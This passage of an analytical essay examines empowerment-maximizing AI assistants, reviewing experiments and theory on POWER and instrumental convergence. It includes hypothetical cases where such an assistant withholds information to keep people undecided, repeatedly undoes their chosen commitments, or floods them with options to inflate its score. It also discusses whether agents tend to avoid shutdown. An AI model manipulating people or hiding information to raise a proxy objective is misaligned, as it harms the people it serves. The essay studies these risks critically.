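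That calculation holds only if the assistant interprets the steps correctly. If a table near the entrance forces everyone to begin by walking towards Y, and the assistant doesn't account for this, it will always open Y and succeed only 25% of the time. It would do far better to ignore the steps and open X.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* uses possible goals rather than estimates of actual ones for a similar reason. It argues that people's goals change and that predictions of them are unavoidably uncertain. However, averaging over possible goals still requires weighting them, and equal weights amount to a prior.

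*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the less confident a system is about a person's preferences, the more it favours preserving or expanding their options. This points in the right direction, but confidence alone doesn't determine which door to open. Suppose p is 0.6 and the other three rooms share the remaining 0.4 equally. The assistant is still very unsure of the goal, with about 1.6 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 2, but opening Y succeeds 60% of the time and opening X only 40%. The larger set of options is the better choice only if the goals it serves are, taken together, more likely than those served by the smaller set.

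### Averages and individuals

Even when the uniform prior is exactly right, opening X fails in a quarter of cases. If the prior describes one person whose goal changes from day to day, that person gets into the right room on three days out of four, so the options work as insurance against those changes. But in a population with settled goals, the same quarter of people never get into the room they want.

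Kreps's diner doesn't yet know what they will want, but a person standing in the hall may already know that they want the room behind Y. In that case, only the assistant is uncertain. The three rooms behind X protect the assistant against a wrong guess but are worth nothing to the person.

A choice can also be better on average but worse for most people. Turner and colleagues give an example that works like choosing between a corridor and a lobby. The corridor leads directly to two rooms. The lobby leads to those two and a third, but takes longer to reach the first two. With a long horizon and independent uniform rewards, the lobby has a POWER of 3/4 and the corridor 2/3. Yet the corridor is better for two-thirds of the possible reward functions, because the best room is one of the two it reaches and the lobby only delays getting there. The lobby is still better on average because the people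 who lose from it lose very little, while the remaining third gain much more.

The average also assumes that people make the best use of their options. Suppose the three rooms behind X have identical unmarked doors and the person has only one try. Under the uniform prior, opening X now succeeds 0.75 × 1/3 = 25% of the time, the same as opening Y. Empowerment is still 1.58 bits because the three doors lead to different rooms. Average attainable value is still 0.75 because one of the doors leads to the goal whenever the goal is behind X.

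Turner and colleagues recognize this problem. They point out that some way of choosing a lottery ticket would pick the winner, but it seems wrong to say that the buyer has the power to win. They suggest scoring a state by the best plan the agent knows about. In an example with five possible final states and rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing about the layout and acts at random averages 0.5. An agent that can find three of the states averages 0.75, and one that can find all five averages 0.83. This suggests that an assistant can help a person as much by telling them about options they already have as by giving them new ones.

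### Is a uniform prior neutral?

Giving every state the same probability of being the goal can still favor some goals over others, because the result depends on how the designer divides the world into states. The same is true of the uniform prior over rewards in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. Suppose the room behind Y is a large kitchen, and the designer counts the cooking area and the dining area as separate states. There are now five states, each with probability 1/5, so the kitchen has twice the weight of any other room and p rises from 0.25 to 0.4.

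If the designer divides the kitchen into four states instead, without any change to the building or the person, p becomes 4/7, or about 0.57, and an assistant that maximizes average attainable value opens Y. An assistant that maximizes empowerment also switches to Y, as long as the person can choose which part of the kitchen to stand in, because Y now gives them 2 bits and X still gives 1.58.

This is an old difficulty in probability theory. *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a set of course notes from the University of Pittsburgh, illustrates it with colours. If we know only that something is either red or not red, indifference gives red a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives black 1/2 and blue 1/2, and the three probabilities add up to 3/2, which is impossible. One possible fix discussed in the notes is to use the finest partition, but a building has no obvious finest partition, since a designer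 can always divide the floor into smaller squares. Even if it had one, people would have no reason to want each square equally often.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* avoids the problem by scaling rewards, but this requires first deciding how much each state counts. For example, weighting rooms by floor area would favour a warehouse over a bathroom.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the prior, and that some priors give the most POWER to a state in which the agent is permanently shut down. So they consider every way of reassigning any given prior's rewards among the states, rather than defending one prior. They prove that a state with more options, in a precise sense, has at least as much POWER as a state with fewer under most of these reassignments. In the door example, suppose one room has a 90% chance of being the goal and the other three share the rest. Three of the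 four rooms that could have the 90% are behind X, so X has more POWER in three of the four cases.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we can learn little about any actual agent from such counts, because an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal. Thorstad is writing about AI agents, but his argument also applies to people who need help. If the 90% belongs to the room behind Y, it doesn't help the person that it could have belonged to a different room. Turner and colleagues themselves note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others.

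Thorstad also splits states to challenge the claim that most goals give an AI agent a reason to avoid being shut down. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see the states in Dreamland as much alike and value them similarly, but that argument is based on what the agent cares about rather than on the number of states.

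Treating all the rooms alike isn't enough to rank every pair of choices, even if everyone agrees on what counts as a room. Tarsney proves this with a construction in which, for four rooms, an assistant can give a person either a veto or a boost. With the veto, the person rules out one room, and each of the other three comes up one-third of the time. With the boost, the room they name comes up half the time, and each of the others comes up one-sixth of the time.

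| | Chance of success with the veto | Chance of success with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Person who is happy in any room but one | 100% | 83% |
| Person who is happy in only one room | 33% | 50% |

The easy-to-please person should have the veto and the hard-to-please person should have the boost, even if every room is equally likely to be the one that matters. The assistant therefore has to know something about the kind of goal the person has. The veto gives about 0.42 bits of empowerment and the boost about 0.21, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment gives everyone the veto, including people who want one particular room.

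## Has empowering people helped them in experiments?

Most experiments with empowering assistants use a simulated person, whose goal the researchers set and can check. Two have involved real people, one with 20 players of a landing game in 2020 and the other with 18 programmers in 2025. The early results, from 2020 to 2024, come from grids and video games. In most of the experiments the empowering assistant beat the alternatives, but some of those alternatives were weak. A few of the empowering assistants did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

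### When a robot guesses the wrong goal

In the simplest test, a 2020 simulation by Du and colleagues, a person is trapped by heavy blocks that a robot can move. The person walks straight towards a goal square whenever the way is clear, and the robot can move a block to any neighbouring open square. One version of the robot estimates the goal from the person's steps. Another maximizes empowerment, which it calculates by simulating 1,000 random futures and counting the different arrangements of person and blocks at the end. Each version had 100 trials with random goals, and a trial failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

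| Robot's method | Success, person in centre | Average steps | Success, person in corner | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, every square a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Goal inference, two possible goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Goal inference, two possible goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 | 100% | 5.24 |
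| Du and colleagues' rough proxy for empowerment | 100% | 6.71 | 99% | 8.79 |
| Robot that knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.1 |

The averages leave out failed trials, so the first row's average of 2.27 steps covers only the half of the trials in which the person arrived.

Goal inference fails because the robot has to put the blocks somewhere, and it has a reason to avoid only the squares that are likely to be the goal. If the true goal is missing from its list of possible goals, the robot gives that square a probability of zero and has no reason to keep blocks off it. If every square is on the list, each one starts with a low probability, and a person with blocks on all four sides can do little to show where they are heading. Once a block is on the goal, a robot that infers goals leaves it there, while an empowering robot would move it because it takes up a square that the person could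 otherwise reach. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, since switching to empowerment would free a person who is stuck.

The empowering robot needs about two more steps than a robot with a correct short list. Whether the extra steps are worthwhile depends on how bad it is to get stuck. If a stuck person loses all 1,000 steps, then based on the figures for the centre, empowerment is better once there is a 0.5% chance that the short list omits the true goal. If the person could get free after ten steps, for instance by shouting at the robot, the list would have to be wrong about 60% of the time for empowerment to be better. The simulated person can't shout, so the experiment probably exaggerates the harm done by a wrong guess.

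### When the estimate of empowerment is poor

The proxy in the table, which measures the spread of final states, worked on Du and colleagues' grid but did badly in harder settings. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers and colleagues compared it with their own estimate of effective empowerment on grids with up to ten blocks. Their estimate comes from a neural network trained to distinguish states that followed a person's action from unrelated ones. With two blocks, their assistant eventually did about as well as the one using the proxy, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, their assistant earned much more reward, and the one using the proxy did worse than a robot moving at random.

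The next experiment used Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which two players prepare dishes. The cook was a program that imitated recorded human play, and the assistant carried ingredients and dishes around the kitchen. The scores are the reward from the dishes.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' proxy | Random action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |
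| Asymmetric advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |

Effective empowerment beat random action by 32% in the cramped room, 21% in the second kitchen and 40% in the ring. Random action is a better baseline here than reward inference, which estimates the cook's reward function from behaviour. Reward inference did much worse than random action in the cramped room and about the same in the other two kitchens, so beating it is weak evidence that empowerment is better than inferring goals. A more capable version of reward inference might have done far better.

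Myers and colleagues describe the proxy as no better than random action, but in the cramped room it got less than a tenth of random action's score. An assistant that merely failed to help should score about as well as a random one, so this assistant must have been getting in the cook's way.

One possible reason is that the spread of final states depends on how far apart they are, not on how many the person can choose between. If a person can end up at either end of a ten-square corridor, the variance of their position is 20.25, and they have 1 bit of empowerment. If they can choose among four adjacent squares, the variance is only 1.25, but they have 2 bits. Another possible reason, which Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) suspect in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, is that the proxy mixes the assistant's own empowerment with the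 person's. In a narrow kitchen, an assistant that keeps its own options open could easily block the cook's way.

The better estimate did well in the same kitchens, so these results don't count against empowerment itself. But they do show that a bad estimate can do harm. Reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards whatever scores highest, including states where the estimate is badly wrong. A high score doesn't reveal the mistake, so someone has to check whether the person is getting anything done.

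Even the better estimate can produce behaviour that is hard to judge. In the ring-shaped kitchen, Myers and colleagues' assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another onion to it. The assistant ignored a second pot that was nearly full, because following the cook's lead gave the cook's actions more effect. This was good help if the cook had a reason for choosing the empty pot, but if the cook hadn't noticed the other one, it would have been better to finish that soup first.

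### How far ahead the assistant looks

Franzmeyer and colleagues used a measure closely related to effective empowerment, the variety of states that another agent, the "leader", may end up in after some number of steps. The two measures are the same if there are no chance events. Otherwise, the variety measure can be high because of luck rather than choice, as it is for a person whose doors open onto random rooms.

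In the first test, a door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. The leader, a simulated agent, wants an apple on the other side. When the helper looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later steps, it held the door open and the leader got the apple. When the helper looked only one step ahead and gave later steps little weight, it did nothing useful.

In the second test, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a dead-end passage, so the leader only needs the helper to stay out of the way. A helper with a long horizon did so. A helper with a short horizon and a high discount factor stood in the entrance to the passage and kept the leader from the apple. A leader in a dead end has few moves available at the next step, so a helper that measures choice one step ahead, but adds it up over a long future, scores higher by keeping the leader in the open. With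 a horizon of 12 steps, which covers the whole grid, the dead end no longer lowers the score, because the leader can walk out again. A helper that received the leader's own reward succeeded in both tests every time.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested Du and colleagues' proxy with every horizon from 1 to 12. It opened the door with horizons of 2 to 5 and left the passage clear with horizons of 1 and 2. Only a horizon of 2 worked in both tests, and the original horizon of 10 failed in both.

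Myers and colleagues found something similar on their grids. An assistant that considered only its immediate effect on the person's influence did far worse than one with a discount factor of 0.9. The person often gains nothing until the robot has finished a sequence of moves, so an assistant that ignores later steps has no reason to start them.

### Comparing options with direct reward

Franzmeyer and colleagues found that, in larger environments, an assistant that maximized the leader's choices could do as well as one given the leader's reward directly, or better. A substitute for the person's true reward may therefore be useful even when the true reward is available.

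In one game, two agents must stand on different sides of an apple at the same time to eat it. The helper earned more reward the harder it was to predict the leader's next move. It learned to forage about as well as a helper given the leader's own reward, and much better than one acting at random. This worked because a leader waiting beside an apple has only one sensible move, staying put, but once the pair have eaten the apple, the leader can head for any of several others. With a trained helper, the unpredictability of the leader's moves averaged 55% of the maximum and its reward 94%, compared with 19% and 4% with a random helper.

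The helper never received the leader's reward function, but it did get some indirect information about the goal. Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated the unpredictability directly from the leader's policy, which had been trained on that reward. A leader that got no reward for apples would have no reason to wait beside one, and the helper would gain nothing by joining it. Effective empowerment also reflects some of what a person wants, because it depends on what they tend to do.

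In a game of tag, three helpers tried to protect a leader from three pursuers. Helpers that maximized the leader's choices protected it better than helpers with the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues attribute this to the timing of the feedback. The leader's reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches it, which gives the helpers little to learn from, whereas its choices shrink as the pursuers close in. This practical advantage in training doesn't mean that maximizing choices is a better goal than the leader's safety. Helpers with a reward that reflected the distance to the nearest pursuer might have done just as well.

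In another test, which involved no movement, a helper handed out three kinds of resource to two consumers, each of whom wanted only two of the kinds. Attempts to consume a resource failed 34% of the time when the helper distributed at random and 8% when it was trained on the consumers' rewards. The failure rate was between 7% and 8% when it was trained on the various measures of choice.

### Twenty people and a lunar lander

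Du and colleagues ran their study with real users in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find the game very difficult. A copilot program received the craft's position and motion and the player's last 20 commands, but not the location of the flags. It changed a command only when it rated another clearly better.

Both versions of the copilot earned reward for landing in the right place. One also earned a bonus based on the spread proxy, calculated from ten random continuations of the flight. So the study tested whether empowerment helped when added to ordinary training, not whether it could replace the landing reward. Each copilot first practised with a simulated pilot and then kept learning while a participant played 50 games with it. The participants didn't know how the copilots differed, and Du and colleagues varied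 which copilot came first.

Participants landed successfully in 33% of games when their copilot had the empowerment bonus and 17% when it didn't (p < 0.0001). The copilot with the bonus slowed and steadied the craft, which gave people time to steer. The copilot without the bonus sometimes took over and flew the wrong way.

The survey results were less clear. On a seven-point scale, participants gave the copilot with the bonus 6.4 for making parts of the task easier, compared with 5.55 for the other copilot. For having enough control over the craft, the scores were 4.7 and 3.6. Of the seven statements in the survey, only the one about making the task easier showed a significant difference after a correction for multiple comparisons. Comments also suggested that the copilot with the bonus, which was steadier, left people with less control of the left and right thrusters. One would expect an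 assistant that raises people's empowerment to make them feel more in control, but the study doesn't establish that this one did, even though people got better results with it.

Simulated pilots with different faults gave mixed results. A pilot that chose a wrong command 30% of the time landed in 11.6% of games when flying alone, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the empowering one. For a pilot that kept repeating its last command, the two copilots did about equally well, at 38.4% and 37.3%.

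The weight on the bonus mattered a great deal. When it was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, so the craft never landed. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated pilots and chose 0.001 because it produced the most landings. Although the assistant may not need to know the player's goal, the designer had to know that the player wanted to land in order to choose the weight this way. The choice of horizon in Franzmeyer and colleagues' tests raises the same problem.

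### Eighteen people and a coding assistant

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2025. Their method cuts off a finished program at a random point. A language model then calculates the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the real continuation, given the code before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole continuation, which falls as the continuation gets longer. They train the assistant to write the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold, and then stop.

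For example, once a programmer starts a loop over a list, the rest of that line is often easy to predict, but what the loop should do with each item is not. The assistant should therefore finish the line and leave the next one to the programmer. It can do this without being told which problem the programmer is solving, and the model that calculates the probabilities is never given the problem either.

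The user study used a quite permissive threshold of 1/16. A run of ten tokens would pass if the model gave each of them a probability of about 76%. The threshold of about 80% that Ellis and colleagues used in simulations fits better with the strictest reading of the idea, that the assistant writes only what is obvious. At that threshold, ten tokens would need a probability of about 98% each. The training programs came from Gemma-3-27B-it, a Google language model, rather than people. They were solutions to 4,138 programming problems, and Ellis and colleagues did not check whether they were correct.

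In the simulations, another language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. The size of the benefit depended on which models were paired. With Gemma as the programmer and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the programmer solved 17.6% of the problems, compared with 7.0% with the best alternative assistant. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as the assistant, it solved 21.8%, compared with 19.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

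In the study with people, 18 participants each worked on one of two Python problems, alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of the two assistants. The baseline assistant was an untrained Llama-3.1-8B that could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

| | Empowerment | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
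| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The 78% who preferred the empowerment assistant were 14 of 18 people. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, which checks only whether people prefer the empowerment assistant. A two-sided test would give 0.031. The difference in relevance was not significant (p = 0.24). Ellis and colleagues report the same preference and acceptance figures in the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

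The often-quoted 31% rise in the acceptance rate is relative, and the absolute rise is just under two percentage points (p = 0.0002). The empowerment assistant made fewer suggestions, so participants accepted fewer in total, about 17 each compared with 21 for the other assistant. They also deleted less text from the suggestions they accepted (p = 0.012), but the empowerment assistant's suggestions were about half as long. The deletions equal 22% of the average suggestion's length for the empowerment assistant and 16% for the other, although accepted suggestions may not have been of average length.

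Acceptance is also a doubtful measure of help, as Ellis and colleagues' simulations show. Llama-3.3-70B, playing the programmer, accepted 54% of suggestions from an untrained Llama assistant limited to ten tokens and 32% of those from the empowerment assistant. Yet it solved 28% of the problems with the empowerment assistant and 16% with the untrained one. For the human participants, Ellis and colleagues report preferences, acceptance and deletions, but not whether people passed more tests or finished sooner.

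People seem to have liked an assistant that interrupted less and stopped earlier, but it is harder to tell how much of that preference came from its stopping at decisions in particular. A better comparison would be an assistant that learned from the same programs but stopped after a fixed or random number of tokens. Ellis and colleagues included such assistants only in the simulations. The order of the tasks may also have helped. Most participants probably had a plan after 25 minutes alone with a problem, and an assistant that completes routine code is most useful to someone who already knows what to write.

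No newer user study of an empowerment-trained assistant seems to have appeared, but work on the rival approach has continued. In *Assistron* (2026), 17 novices used a joystick and spoken commands to make a robot rearrange objects, while the robot inferred what they were trying to do. This halved the time they spent actively controlling it, compared with using the joystick alone. The tasks and measures differ too much to compare the results with those from Lunar Lander or the coding study, and nobody has yet tested the two approaches side by side with real users.

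### What the experiments did not measure

Nearly all these tasks let people recover from a choice. A robot can move a block back, a programmer can retype a line, and the cook can start another dish. No one in the experiments had to give up an option for good to get something better, as people do when they sell a house or have a child. The closest case is the landing in Lunar Lander, which ends the game, and too much weight on empowerment stopped people from succeeding there.

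The tasks were also short. The coding participants had 15 minutes with each assistant, and the players had 50 games. Neither study followed people afterwards to see whether they had become more skilled or more dependent on help. In almost every experiment, the assistant had only one person to help, and nobody else was present who might lose out.

The environments may also have favoured empowerment. Freeing a trapped person or opening a door for them gives them more options and brings them closer to their goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead generated one-step worlds at random. They found that empowerment and the ability to attain goals were correlated, but the same state was best by both measures only about half the time.

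Most importantly, everyone in these experiments had a fixed goal. The simulated people wanted a particular square, apple or dish, and the real people were trying to land between two flags or solve an assigned problem. One of the main arguments for empowerment is that people change their minds and often don't know what they want, but no experiment has included a person like that.

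## Why would such an assistant hoard options and block commitments?

Using an option usually ends it. Someone who has saved enough for either a car or a boat can choose between them only until they buy one. Buying the car is what the savings were for, but an objective that adds up empowerment over time counts the purchase as a loss, because the choice adds to the score at every step it stays open and the car adds nothing.

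In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues call this kind of conflict perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment. Their example is a family that chooses to have a child and then has far fewer places to go on holiday. Myers and colleagues don't want assistants to obstruct that choice, but nothing in their formula rules it out.

The comparison can be very lopsided. Suppose a couple takes one holiday a year and can choose among eight destinations without a child (3 bits of empowerment) or two with one (1 bit). If γ is 0.9 per year, the difference from next year onwards adds up to 18 bits. The choice of whether to have a child is worth at most 1 bit and happens once. These totals don't depend on how much the couple wants the child, though they would change if the designer also counted the new choices that a child brings.

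### Four doors that lock

Suppose a person stands in a hall with four doors. Each leads to a room where they can stay as long as they like, but the door locks behind them and only the assistant can open it. The person wants to be in one particular room and gets 1 point for every step there. The discount factor is 0.9, and the assistant's score is the sum of the person's one-step empowerment.

If the assistant leaves the person alone, they walk into the right room and stay. They collect 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, for a total of 9 points. The assistant scores 2 bits at the first step, when the person can still choose among four rooms. After that it scores nothing, because nothing the person does inside the room changes where they will be.

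The assistant can score higher by carrying the person back to the hall after every visit. The person then has to choose again each time and is in the right room only every second step, but the assistant scores 2 bits every time they return to the hall.

| | Person's points | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone, γ = 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 bits |
| Carried back, γ = 0.9 | 4.7 | 10.5 bits |
| Left alone, γ = 0.99 | 99 | 2.0 bits |
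| Carried back, γ = 0.99 | 50 | 100.5 bits |

The person loses about half of their reward and the assistant's score goes up fivefold. With a longer horizon, the person still loses about half, but the assistant gains fifty times as much.

Looking further ahead doesn't help either. It helped in the dead-end test by Franzmeyer and colleagues because the leader could walk back out, but in the hall the door locks. However many steps ahead the assistant looks, a person in a locked room has an empowerment of 0, while carrying them back scores at least 9.5 bits in total.

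A designer who knows the person's goal can limit the harm by rewarding the assistant with the person's points plus a bonus for empowerment, as Du and colleagues did for Lunar Lander. In the hall with γ at 0.9, the assistant leaves the person alone as long as the bonus is less than half a point per bit. Above that, it carries them back. In Lunar Lander, too large a bonus similarly made the copilot hover.

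### A reason to keep people undecided

Effective empowerment has a second problem. It can never exceed the entropy of the person's actions, meaning how unpredictable they are. Ellis and colleagues derive this limit in a single step:

information between action and future = entropy of the action − entropy of the action once the future is known

The last term can't be negative, so the information can't be larger than the entropy of the action. Someone who always takes the same door therefore scores 0, while someone who is equally likely to take any of four doors can score up to 2 bits.

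Suppose a person drives to work every morning by one of four routes. The same route is always the quickest, but the person can't compare them and picks at random. They get 1 point each time they take the quickest route. The assistant knows which one it is and can tell them or keep quiet.

| γ = 0.9, looking one step ahead | Person's points | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant keeps quiet | 2.5 | 20 bits |
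| Assistant tells them | 10 | 0 |

An assistant that maximizes effective empowerment doesn't tell the person which route is quickest. Under the original definition, the person has 2 bits of empowerment every morning whether or not they know the quickest route, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment in that sense has no reason to hide the answer or to give it.

No published experiment seems to have shown an assistant doing this, but the experiments gave assistants little opportunity to do it. Ellis and colleagues trained their coding assistant on finished programs, which never rewarded it for making the programmer's next decision harder. Franzmeyer and colleagues came closer in their larger games, where they rewarded the helper when the leader's next move was harder to predict. But they froze the leader's policy before training the helper, so the helper could change the leader's situation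 but not how the leader made decisions. An assistant that talks to people, recommends things to them or decides what they see can change both their situation and how they make decisions.

Such an assistant can also make choosing harder by offering too many options. As *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) points out, a robot that maximizes empowerment would give people as many options as possible. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 3 wants one item, worth 1 to them, and values the others at 0. They pick it 87% of the time from a menu of four but only 17% of the time from a menu of 100, even though the larger menu raises their empowerment from 2 bits to 6.6. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* similarly criticizes the empowerment literature in general for ignoring people's limited rationality.

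### Is only the assistant unsure?

A defender of effective empowerment could reply that people can be unpredictable even when they have decided what they want. Four people may each know which room they want, but the assistant can't predict which door the next one will take because it doesn't know who wants which room. On this view, a high score means that people with different goals can all act on them, and an assistant has no reason to make anyone waver.

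The reply is partly right. The entropy of an action is part information about the goal and part randomness that remains once the goal is known. The whole 2 bits is information about the goal for four decided people, but randomness for one person who wavers. The assistant gets the same score in both cases because effective empowerment doesn't distinguish between the two parts. For a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who chooses between a room worth 1 and a room worth 0, only about 16% of the entropy is information about the goal.

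The reply also depends on what the assistant remembers. The main formula in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* takes the current state as given, while the version in the proof takes all the person's past actions as given too. Myers and colleagues consider this difference unimportant in practice if the state includes a record of the past. In the hall, however, the difference determines whether the assistant leaves people alone.

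Suppose each user has one fixed favourite among the four rooms, each room is the favourite of equally many users, and γ is 0.9. Following Myers and colleagues, the assistant measures how much information an action gives about the state a random number of steps later.

| | Leaves the person in the room | Carries them back every time |
|---|---|---|
| No record of earlier choices | 2 bits | 5.5 bits |
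| Full record of earlier choices | 2 bits | 1.1 bits |

If the assistant keeps no record of a person's earlier choices, it treats every return to the hall as a fresh choice by someone whose goal is unknown. It therefore gains by carrying people back after they have made up their minds. If it keeps a record, it learns the person's goal from their first choice and can predict all the later ones, so those add nothing to the empowerment it is maximizing. It then does better to leave the person in the room, where their one choice has a lasting effect.

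A full record therefore fixes the hall example, at least for people whose minds are made up, but not the drive to work. Once an assistant has learned what a decided person wants, that person's actions add nothing more to its score, so any further score must come from people who waver or whose goals change. Under this formula, the commuter who picks at random adds only about 0.2 bits in total, but that is still more than the zero the assistant gets for telling them the quickest route.

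An assistant could also gain by staying ignorant. If Ellis and colleagues gave their probability model information about which problem the programmer is solving, it could predict more of the program, and by the same rule the assistant would write more of it. The line between routine code and a "real decision" therefore depends partly on how much information the designer gives the model, not only on what the programmer would like to decide.

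### Does the problem go away in the long run?

Jacob Cannell argued in 2022 that a powerful AI would not need a detailed model of human values if it empowered people instead. Almost anyone with long-term plans needs knowledge, health, money and time, so the best way to prepare for one distant goal is much the same as for another. He accepted that such an AI would always favour saving over spending, but answered that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people want. The AI would have to handle short-term wants separately, and he expected it to learn those directly without much difficulty.

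Cannell also thought that many of the apparent conflicts are not real. Someone who spends money on an outing with friends is converting one kind of influence into another, and only something like an expensive meal alone is a pure loss of options. He explained the hovering copilot similarly. Lunar Lander ends at touchdown, but a real pilot has limited fuel and a life after the flight, so an assistant that planned far enough ahead would try to land the craft safely.

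A longer horizon is a good answer for commitments that lead to further options. Medical training closes off other careers for years and then opens up many kinds of work. An assistant with a short horizon might discourage it, but one with a longer horizon would probably support it.

It doesn't work for commitments that people value for their own sake. The person wants to be in the room in the hall even though it leads nowhere else, and with γ at 0.99 instead of 0.9, the assistant gains even more by taking them out of it. People who have a child, marry, or settle near their parents are often pursuing their longest-term goals, which a separate system for short-term wants would miss. Cannell recognized sex and reproduction as the main exception to his account of human motives. He suggested that they would matter less to people who had left their biological bodies behind, but that doesn't address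 couples who want a child now.

The other objection is that people discount the future. Cannell's argument is exact only in the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. For someone who gets the same reward every year and discounts it by 3% a year, the first ten years account for 26% of the total value and the first thirty for 60%. At 10% a year, the figures are 65% and 96%. The short-term part that he set aside could be most of what a person cares about. He agreed that people discount the future, but expected them to become more patient as AI made the future easier to predict and lives became longer. That may happen, but an assistant has to serve people who discount the future as they do now.

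An assistant that only counts options never finds a good time to use them up, even for a very patient person. Suppose the number of different things someone could buy is proportional to their savings. Spending half the savings then lowers their empowerment by 1 bit at every later step, a discounted total of 9 bits with γ at 0.9 and 99 bits with γ at 0.99. If the purchase doesn't create new options, nothing offsets that loss, no matter when the person buys. Cannell suggested tuning the assistant's discount rate to match the person's, which would reduce the loss but give the assistant no reason to favour spending.

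### Why people give up options

In the cases so far, people lost options as a side effect of getting something else. People also sometimes give up an option because they are better off without it.

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz studied people whose plans change merely because time passes. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but, once the 30 days have passed, prefer $100 immediately to $110 the next day. A person who foresees this change may want to commit in advance to waiting for the $110. Strotz showed that these reversals never happen if each further day of delay reduces value by the same factor. The standard formulas in assistance research discount this way, with a constant γ, so the people they model never have this reason to commit in advance.

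Thomas Schelling described a different reason in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to convince the seller that $16,000 is the most they will pay. The buyer can make this true by signing an enforceable bet with a third party under which they forfeit a large sum if they pay more. Once the seller knows about the bet, the seller has no reason to hold out for a higher price. The buyer has lost the ability to pay $18,000 but has a better chance of getting the house for $16,000.

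Each of these moves, by itself, reduces the person's options, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment would tend to advise against it. The assistant would miss the benefit because empowerment doesn't reflect how the person's later self, or someone they are bargaining with, might exploit the option.

### Trials of commitment

The best-known field test is *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), by Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin. They surveyed 1,777 current and former customers of a bank in the Philippines and offered a random 710 of them a new savings account. Customers who opened one could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or savings amount they had chosen. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, so the restriction was its only special feature.

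Of the 710 people, 202 (28%) opened the account. After a year, average savings in the whole group that received the offer had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group. Results varied widely within the group, and about half of those who opened an account put in little or nothing after the first deposit. At a follow-up after about two and a half years, the difference between the groups was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

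*Female Empowerment* (2010), by the same researchers, found that women offered the account gained more say in household decisions, especially those who had had less say to begin with. One plausible explanation is that relatives can't ask a woman for money she can't withdraw. If so, restricting one kind of choice gave these women more influence overall. An assistant that looked only at what each woman could do with her money next week would have advised against the account, while one that modelled the whole household over several years might have recognized this benefit.

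Later trials found that binding oneself helps some people and harms others:

- **Smoking.** In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines an account whose balance would go to charity if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the effect was still there in a surprise test at 12 months.
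- **Saving for health.** Pascaline Dupas and Jonathan Robinson tested metal boxes for savings in Kenya, in *Why Don't the Poor Save More?* (2013). A box that people could open themselves raised spending on preventive health by about two-thirds. A box that they couldn't open until they reached their target had no clear effect on that spending, probably because people didn't want to tie up money they might need in an emergency.
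- **Regular saving.** In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John let savers in the Philippines choose both a plan of regular deposits and their own penalty for abandoning it. Average savings rose, but 55% of those who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty.
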